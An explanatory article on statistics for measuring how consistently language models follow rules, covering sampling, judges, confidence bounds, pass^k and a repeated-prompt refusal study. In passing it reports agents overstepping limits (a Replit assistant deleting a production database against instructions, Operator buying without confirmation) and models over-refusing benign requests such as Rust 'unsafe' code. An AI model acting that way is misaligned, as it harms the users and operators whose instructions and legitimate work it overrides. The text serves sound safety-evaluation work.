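# Measuring how consistently language models follow the same rule across samples and contexts

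## What it means to follow a rule consistently

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots and software agents built on these models work under rules, which are instructions about what the model must or must not do. Whoever sets a rule intends it to hold in every situation it covers. The developer who trains the model sets some rules, such as not helping anyone make a bomb. The operator, a business that builds a product on the model, adds its own, such as never refusing a refund before looking up the order. The user may add more, such as answering in French or leaving the production database alone.

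Whether a model follows a rule rarely has a yes-or-no answer. The same model can follow the rule in one response and break it in another, even when the prompt is identical or only its wording changes. Consistency is the degree to which the outcome (followed or broken) stays the same across repeated samples and different contexts, regardless of whether that outcome is good.

### How one request gets many answers

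Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Everything the model reads before it answers is its context: the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of the conversation), the earlier turns, any documents or tool results, and the latest request. From the context the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

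p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the choice spreads beyond the top-scoring tokens. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. An answer is a long chain of such draws.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case, a customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens. The scores stay fixed and only the temperature changes:

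| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Suppose the operator forbids the agent from denying a request before looking up the order. With the same model, rule and request, the agent breaks the rule in roughly 1 run out of 1,000 at temperature 0.5, about 19 at temperature 1 and about 79 at temperature 2. In a real answer of several hundred tokens, each early token also affects all the later ones, so one unlikely token can lead the agent to act quite differently.

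The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting value, the seed. The same seed, model, context and computing conditions produce the same answer every time, but fixing the seed doesn't change the probability of the other answers, which users with other seeds will get.

Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. In the toy case, the agent would look up the order every time. In theory this removes all variation, but some remains on real servers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave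 Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

The variation arises because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order gives slightly different scores, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When He used software that kept the order fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small case of the same effect, in which one prompt's answer in a batch of eight diverged at token 58 from its answer when run alone, while larger batches happened to match. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy answers also differed with the type and number of chips, and that higher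 numerical precision nearly removed the differences.

Outside testers often cannot control the sampling settings. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count long rows of identical items, and found that 33 offered no control over temperature and another 25 accepted no seed. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. Setting the temperature to zero, where Dai and Fan could do so, did little to make outcomes repeatable. Across five repeats, the one model in their comparison with its temperature fixed at zero gave the same right-or-wrong outcome at 83% of the lengths they retested, while independent draws would have agreed at 87%. In practice, then, a context determines a distribution of answers, and any single answer is one draw from it.

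### Violations, judges and rates

An answer that breaks the rule is a violation. For a context x, the violation probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled answer to x is a violation. This probability depends on both the model and its settings. In the toy case, changing only the temperature raised it from 0.001 to 0.079. Testers estimate p(x) by sampling answers to x and counting the violations.

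The compliance rate is the share of answers that follow the rule, averaged over a stated set of contexts, or one minus the average of p(x). The set has to be stated because the same model will get a high rate on easy requests and a lower one on hard requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, uses "compliance" differently, to mean giving the requester what they asked for, which counts as a violation here.

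A person, a short program or another language model has to judge whether each answer broke the rule, and the judge's mistakes look just like the model's. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, a model that never breaks the rule will appear to break it 1% of the time. Larsen had two judge models sort the same answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. For 81 prompts, one tested model's answers received different labels in different greedy runs, and Larsen traced at least nine of those changes to the judge alone.

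### Average, variation and worst case

A compliance rate measures how often the model follows the rule on average. It doesn't show how much the verdict varies or how bad the worst context is, though readers tend to infer both from it.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both have a compliance rate of 99%. Model A follows the rule with probability 0.99 on every prompt, while Model B always follows it on 99% of prompts and never follows it on the remaining 1%. The highest violation probability on any prompt is therefore 0.01 for A and 1 for B.

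The variation differs just as sharply. Score each answer 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The total variance of the score then splits in two:

total variance = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x) across prompts

The first term is variation between runs of the same prompt, and the second is variation between prompts. For Model A, the first term is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the second is zero. For Model B, the first is zero and the second is 0.0099. The totals are equal, and one cannot distinguish the models from a single overall rate.

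The two models behave very differently in use. If a tester runs any one prompt through Model A 100 times, there is a 63% chance of at least one violation. Model B either violates the rule every time on a given prompt or never does, so repeating a prompt reveals nothing new, and the tester has to try other prompts to find violations. An operator who blocks a bad answer and asks Model A again will nearly always get a good one, but Model B will fail on that prompt every time. Anyone who learns which prompts cause violations can therefore make Model B break the rule at will.

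Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, raise the same complaint about average accuracy, which does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Their own measure of consistency gives each task a score of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. A task that comes out half and half scores 0. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. If keeping the rule counts as success, Model A gets about 0.96 and Model B a perfect 1, in spite of its hopeless prompts. A model that broke the rule every single time would also get a perfect 1. (The related measure pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed, does penalise steady failure.)

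Such a measure is acceptable as long as nobody reads it as a safety score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can look fine on average. The worst context also depends on which contexts are considered, whether ordinary traffic, a fixed test set or anything an attacker might write.

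Greedy decoding can also turn variation between runs into variation between prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, repeats a warning from Miller about this. In Miller's true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4. These figures assume that the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and that greedy decoding pushes each chance to 0 or 1. Greedy decoding could make Model A look better than it is. If each of its violations depends on one unlikely token, a test at temperature 0 will find none, but users at temperature 1 will still see one in every hundred answers.

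### Format rules, operator policies and safety prohibitions

A few lines of code can check whether a reply follows a format rule. Dai and Fan told Claude Sonnet 5 to return its count as a bare integer, and it did so in 159 of 160 replies. They then asked for the count in English words, as four spaced digits, or as its last digit alone. The model gave only the requested format in 40, 19 and 12 of 160 replies, respectively. In the rest, it first stated the number in a sentence. All four rules are easy to state and check, yet compliance ranged from 99% to under 8%, so a model's compliance with one format rule is a poor guide to its compliance with another.

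Checking compliance with an operator's policy usually takes more information, because the violation may be an action and the judge has to know what the agent did and in what order. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

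The company that develops a model sets its safety prohibitions, and operators and users are not supposed to be able to lift them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published rulebook as a fairly small set of hard rules that users and operators cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can. Under the October 2025 wording (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that require refusal or a safe partial answer. A hard rule therefore bars the model from helping a user with a bomb, but a user can generally override the default against abuse by asking for a roast.

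Tests of consistency need to treat hard rules and defaults differently. If a model's verdict on a hard rule changes from one context to another, at least one of its answers violated the rule. But a model should change its default behaviour when the user asks for something else, so a tester who counts every such change as inconsistency will penalize the model for behaving correctly.

### Refusal as a stand-in

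Much of the safety evidence covers only whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is narrower than rule-following. Larsen's 876 prompts, for example, come from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of such requests. These tests are attractive because each takes one request and one answer, and the judge needs only the text.

Refusal tests don't cover failures like the deleted database, where the user asked for ordinary work and the agent broke a rule while doing it. They also mostly test a rule that the model learned in training, and a model may follow that rule reliably but be careless with an instruction its operator has just written. A model can also pass these tests by refusing everything. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found that models refused a request for a study plan in synthetic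 biology and another for code that used "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust. Nor does a fall in harmful answers always mean that a model is following the rule more consistently. Larsen found the fewest harmful answers at the highest temperature, but suspects that the answers had become less coherent.

Refusal rates are decent evidence about refusing, but generalizing from them to operator policies or to agents with tools requires an extra assumption that the refusal tests do not support.

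### When the rule itself is unclear

Sometimes verdicts vary through no fault of the model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule "minimize harm" as an example. A reader who counts only physical harm and one who also counts damage to feelings or reputation will reach different verdicts on the same answer. In one of the paper's dialogues, GPT-4 plays an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. During an epidemic lockdown, it shuts a couple in the elevator to protect them. It lets them out after being told that time has passed, on the grounds that keeping them in now risks more harm. Both actions can be defended under the same rule.

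Larsen's results fit this. Larsen counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 answers got the same label. By this measure, 89.3% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen attributes the instability to uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. The self-harm sample is too small to rely on, but the gap is large.

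Models that judge answers against rules run into the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues gave three leading models OpenAI's full rulebook and 5,000 answers to check against it. One model flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, while the other two flagged about 36%. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the resulting plan on the grounds that nothing in it was false, and another failed it on the grounds that leaving out established theories sacrifices accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversight.

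A judge model's verdict on the same exchange can also change with the number of rules it is given. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) tested six judge models on 500 exchanges, first with one rule at a time and then with all 57 rules of a simplified OpenAI rulebook. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted by a statistically significant amount for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. In one exchange, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation of that rule when given all 57. A model's compliance rate can therefore rise because the judge's instructions changed, even if the model's answers are identical.

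He et al. rewrote ambiguous rules to make them clearer, then had a panel of judge models apply them to 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The judges agreed with one another significantly more often than they had under the original wording, even though the model that wrote the answers was unchanged.

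## What a given number of samples can show

Even if the rule is clear and the judge makes no mistakes, the share of violations in a test is only an estimate, because a second batch of samples could give a different count. The tester can use statistics to calculate how far off the estimate might be, but only if they know which samples are independent.

### Counting violations

Take one context and sample n answers to it independently. Each answer breaks the rule with the same violation probability, p. The number of violations, x, then follows the binomial distribution:

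P(x violations) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items out of n. The natural estimate of p is p̂ = x/n. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically lands from the truth, is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Ten violations in 1,000 samples give an estimate of 1%, a standard error of 0.31 percentage points and an interval from 0.38% to 1.62%. The "95%" describes the method: if many testers repeated the whole exercise, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true p.

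When violations are rare, the textbook 95% interval can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. If a test finds no violations, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so even five clean samples appear to prove that the model never breaks the rule. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the textbook interval for this reason among others. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the interval when samples are plentiful.) McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the tester takes 600 samples, the interval contains the true rate only 45.2% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from the 55% of tests that find no violations.

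### When every sample is clean

A clean test still supports an upper bound on p. The chance that n independent answers all keep the rule is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A hundred clean samples put the violation probability below 2.95%, and a thousand put it below 0.30%. To support a rate below one in a million, a tester needs 2,995,731 clean samples.

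Three million samples are enough only if none contains a violation. If one does, the tester needs about 4.7 million samples in total to support the same claim. A model whose true rate is one violation per two million answers has only a 22% chance of producing three million samples without a violation, so many models that meet the standard would fail the test.

Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of that practice, warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The bound depends only on the number of samples, so ten clean answers give a bound of 26% whether the model never breaks the rule being tested or breaks it once in a thousand answers. The bound also covers only violations the judge catches. If the judge misses half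 of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 6/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turned the calculation round and asked how often a model with a given violation rate would pass a test with no violations:

| True violation rate | 250 samples | 520 samples | 2,100 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
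| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 520-sample column matches the size of the AdvBench collection. A clean result there, with no violations, puts the violation rate below 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean run of 520 is about 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% violation rate as from one with a 1% rate, which is decent evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. A test that is informative about common violations can therefore be useless for rare ones.

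Comparing two models' violation rates takes more data than showing that one model's rate is below a limit. A tester needs 299 samples with no violations to conclude that a model's violation rate is below 1%. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### The exact interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of violations. Its upper limit, p_U, is the rate at which x or fewer violations would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower limit, p_L, is the rate at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance:

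Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p_U^k · (1 − p_U)^(n − k) = 0.025

Σ (k = x to n) C(n, k) · p_L^k · (1 − p_L)^(n − k) = 0.025

Software solves both equations using the beta distribution. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). When x is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Papers call both figures "95%" bounds, so it helps to check which one a paper means.

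For 1,000 samples the interval looks like this:

| Violations | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 0.0025% | 0.56% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1.83% |

The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one after a single violation, but less than four times after ten. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, where they sampled one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero, but they saw four at 1.0, and the limits jumped as those answers came in. A tester who watches the count and stops when it looks good can therefore get a flattering interval, so the 95% guarantee holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

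The Clopper-Pearson interval is called "exact" because it contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but the percentage is often higher, which makes the interval wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which uses the data to update a prior belief about p. The choice hardly matters when no sample violates the rule. For 1,000 samples without a violation, the two-sided upper limit is 0.37% by Clopper-Pearson, 0.38% by Wilson, and 0.37% by the Bayesian method if every value of p is assumed equally likely beforehand.

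Measuring a rare rate takes far more samples than bounding it. By McGrath and Burke's figures, a Clopper-Pearson interval with a margin of error equal to 40% of the rate needs about 34,000 samples if the rate is one in a thousand, and about 34 million if it is one in a million. Later sections cover estimators that need fewer samples.

### Many samples of one prompt

If 1,000 samples of one prompt contain no violations, the violation probability for that prompt is below about 0.3%, but the samples are almost no evidence about other prompts. For example, Model B from the previous section always breaks the rule on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A tester who picks one prompt at random and samples it 1,000 times has a 99% chance of finding no violations in Model B, compared with 0.004% if they sample 1,000 different prompts once each. For Model A, which breaks the rule in 1% of answers to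 any prompt, the chance of finding no violations is 0.004% in both tests.

Most tests fall somewhere in between, with J prompts and m samples of each. The variance of the estimated violation rate is then

variance between prompts / J + variance within prompts / (J · m)

More samples per prompt shrink only the second term. For 100 prompts with ten samples each, the textbook formula assumes 1,000 independent samples and gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points for a 1% rate. That is correct for Model A. Model B always gives the same answer to a prompt, so the tester has only 100 independent observations, and the correct standard error is 0.99 points.

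Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeated sampling reduces the variance of the average score. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, sampling four cuts it by half, and sampling an unlimited number would cut it by only two-thirds.

Survey statisticians summarise the loss in the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. A cluster is any group of samples that tend to come out alike. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For Model A ρ is 0, and for Model B it is 1. Small correlations matter too. With 25 samples per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 samples have an effective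 sample size of about 290.

Different prompts can also form a cluster if they share a template or a source text. Miller measured how much such clusters affect the standard error, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. The increase was 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction is therefore hard to guess without looking at the data.

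The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does the equivalent by resampling whole clusters. Both methods need enough clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even the clustered intervals were too narrow on small datasets.

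If a test finds no violations, the tester cannot estimate ρ, because every answer has the same verdict. The cautious approach is to count each prompt once. If 100 prompts with ten samples each produce no violations, the tester can safely claim an average violation rate below 3%. Claiming a rate below 0.3% requires assuming that repeated answers to a prompt are independent, which the tester cannot check from these results.

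Readers can't always make the correction from published results. As Kaur recounts, Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, described a test with 328 held-out prompts and five sampled answers to each. On four prompts, the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the report doesn't give the number of bad answers. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five, the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

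Independence can fail in other ways. If an agent deletes a file in one run and the next run starts without that file, the second run is a different test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore limits its formulas for repeated runs to trials that start from a reset environment. Kaur counts a hundred attacks by a human expert as one trial if each attack is adapted to the last reply. All of these bounds apply only to the population the prompts came from. Finding no violations on textbook requests sets no limit on the violation rate in real traffic unless the tester can argue that the requests resemble that traffic.

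### pass^k

Researchers who run each task several times often want one number for how repeatable the outcome is. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one, pass^k, and tested customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each agent had a policy document and tools for changing a database, and another language model played the customer. A run succeeded if the final database matched the one correct outcome and the agent had given the customer the required information.

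Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits someone who can test several pieces of code and keep the one that works. A customer gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

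In *τ-bench*, an agent could break the policy by issuing a refund without first asking the customer to confirm, and still pass because the database would end up correct. So to measure rule-following with pass^k, the tester has to define success as following the rule.

If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The denominator counts the ways to pick k of the n runs, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. A more obvious method, raising the success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power, gives 16.8%.

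The two answers differ because the curve p^8 bends upwards. A lucky set of runs raises the plug-in estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it, so the estimate is too high on average. If the agent's true success rate is exactly 0.8, its true pass^8 is 16.8%. Over many repeats of the ten-run test, the plug-in estimate averages 28.7% and the counting formula averages 16.8%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves the general result that the expected value of C(c, k) is C(n, k) · p^k, so dividing C(c, k) by C(n, k) gives p^k on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the exact mean and variance of the plug-in estimate and also finds that it is too high on average.

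An estimate that is right on average can still be far off on a single task. With ten runs, the counting formula for pass^8 can give only 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use the same example of 8 successes in 10 and read the result as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. That reading is too confident, because the Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%, so the true pass^8 for that task could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 82%.

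In their own experiment, one extra success in 16 runs more than doubled the pass^8 score. They tested a customer-support agent built on GPT-5.2, with 16 runs for each combination of task and simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a customer could get a refund, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, depending on the personality, for success rates of 0.88 and 0.94. The pass^8 score was 0.23 with 14 successes and 0.50 with 15.

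Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise but not the plug-in method's bias, so benchmarks use the counting formula, which needs at least k runs of every task. When k equals n, the number of runs per task, the formula gives the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that share beside the plain success rate.

The phrase "eight users in a row" is also misleading, because pass^8 describes eight attempts at the same task. If every retail task in *τ-bench* had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or 1.9%. The reported figure was about 25% because the tasks differed, and GPT-4o nearly always succeeded on some of them. But eight customers who each bring a random task would all be served well only about 1.9% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when runs share some hidden condition, which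 in *τ-bench* is the task, pass^k is never below the average success rate raised to the power k. It treats a large gap between the two as a warning against assuming independence.

### Majority share and outcome consistency

The majority share is the fraction of runs that received the most common verdict. Larsen calls it the Safety Stability Index. With Larsen's three verdicts (refusal, partial answer and full answer), it ranges from one-third to 1. Larsen also reports a flip rate, the share of prompts whose answers did not all get the same verdict.

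Both measures depend on the tester's choices. Larsen's average flip rate across four models was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance with the harmful request, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Larsen calls a prompt unstable below a cut-off of 0.8, but the share of unstable prompts for Qwen3-8B was 8.6% with a cut-off of 0.7 and 17.8% with one of 0.9. The number of runs also changes the result. A prompt with a 1% violation probability has an 18% chance of showing a flip in 20 runs, and is almost certain to show one if it is run 1,000 times.

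Outcome consistency is the (2p̂ − 1)² score of Rabanser and colleagues from the previous section. They divide the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p̂(1 − p̂), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtract the result from 1. The quantity (2p − 1)² is also the probability that two independent runs get the same verdict, p² + (1 − p)², rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

With only a few runs, a model looks more consistent than it is on both majority share and outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should have a majority share of 0.5 and an outcome consistency of 0. Over five runs, its scores will average 0.69 and 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared without a correction.

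### The same data, scored three ways

The table applies each score to a single prompt with ten runs, counting an answer that keeps the rule as a success:

| Runs that kept the rule | Violation rate | pass^8 (estimate) | Majority share | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 of 10 | 10% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 8 of 10 | 20% | 2.2% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.00 |
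| 1 of 10 | 90% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A model that keeps the rule 90% of the time and one that keeps it 10% of the time both get an outcome consistency of 0.64, because (1.8 − 1)² and (0.2 − 1)² are equal. Both also have a majority share of 0.9. With only two possible verdicts, outcome consistency equals (2 × majority share − 1)², so on a single prompt either score can be calculated from the other.

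For Models A and B the true values are known, so no estimation is necessary. Model C is a third hypothetical model that breaks the rule every time:

| Model | Violation rate | pass^8 | pass^100 | Majority share | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 92.3% | 36.6% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| B | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same violation rate, but pass^k distinguishes them. A's pass^k falls from 99% at k = 1 to 36.6% at k = 100, which shows that its failures are scattered across runs, while B's stays at 99% because it always fails on the same prompts. B is no safer than A in mixed traffic, where each of 100 requests is a fresh draw, because both models have the same 36.6% chance of completing all 100 without a violation.

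To estimate how often a model will break a rule in ordinary use, an operator needs the violation rate over a sample of that use, with an interval that accounts for clusters. pass^k is the right score for a system that will receive the same request repeatedly, such as a nightly job. Outcome consistency helps an auditor predict whether a second test of the same prompts would produce the same verdicts, and the majority share serves the same purpose when there are more than two labels.

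All three scores need to be reported with the violation rate. Outcome consistency and the majority share can't distinguish B from C. pass^k falls as violations rise, but many different violation rates can produce the same value. A pass^8 of 25% could come from a model that keeps the rule 84% of the time on every prompt (a 16% violation rate), or from one that always keeps it on a quarter of prompts and never on the others (a 75% violation rate).

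*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data-analysis tasks, gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each task. In one group of 48 tasks, the model made every decision correctly in all three attempts on 31% of the tasks, and in at least one attempt on 54%. In another group of 18 tasks, both figures were zero. The gap between the two figures was smaller in the second group, so by that measure the model was more consistent on the tasks where it never succeeded.

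Some researchers would drop such scores altogether. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) found that rankings by pass@k were unstable when models had few attempts, and recommends a Bayesian estimate of the plain success rate, with an interval around it. This is sound advice for ranking models, but a success rate alone would not show the difference between A and B. Many safety reports don't yet give even the plain rate in a usable form. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None gave the correlation between samples, which a reader would need to calculate a valid interval around the rate.

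## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

The most direct test of consistency is to give a model the same prompt many times and compare its decisions. Researchers have done this with chatbots that should refuse harmful requests and, more recently, with agents that can issue refunds or delete files.

### Larsen's refusal experiment

Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests had no added text designed to get around the models' training. Each model responded to every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

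In the October 2026 revision of the study, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers, depending on the model. That range mixes chance differences between runs with the effect of changing the temperature. Comparing only the five answers at each temperature removes the temperature effect:

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 answers |
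|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

On average, the flip rate rises from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at 1.0, and about half of that rise occurs by 0.3. The last column is higher partly because 20 answers have more chances to disagree than five.

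Other papers sometimes overstate this result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites an earlier version of Larsen's study for the claim that models frequently alternate between refusing and complying when given the same harmful prompt. In the revised version of Larsen's study, about three-quarters of requests got the same label every time.

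The flips are concentrated in requests where the harm is debatable, especially copyright requests, which got a full answer 45.9% of the time. Only 22% of hacking requests and 20% of misinformation requests were unstable. These figures are rough because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterwards, and a third fitted no category. Still, the overall flip rate is a poor measure of how consistently a model refuses plainly dangerous requests.

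Larsen also measured how often a single answer gives the correct verdict, treating the majority label of all 20 answers as correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, one answer matched the majority 92.5% of the time with temperatures pooled. Using three answers raised this to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, one answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at 1.0.

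The 92.5% figure only restates the average stability score, because the chance that one answer drawn from the 20 matches the majority equals the majority's share. The majority is also an odd standard of correctness for a safety rule. If a model gives bomb instructions in 3 of 20 answers, the majority label is "refusal", and a test that reports a refusal counts as correct even though the violation probability is around 15%. Taking a majority vote over more samples would make the test even more likely to miss these violations.

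An attacker who can keep asking needs only one bad answer. Larsen calculated that the median request would take two attempts to get a full answer, but this covers only the 454 combinations of model and request (13% of the total) that produced at least one full answer in the experiment. The calculation leaves out most requests with a violation probability of about 1%, because they would usually produce no full answer in 20 tries.

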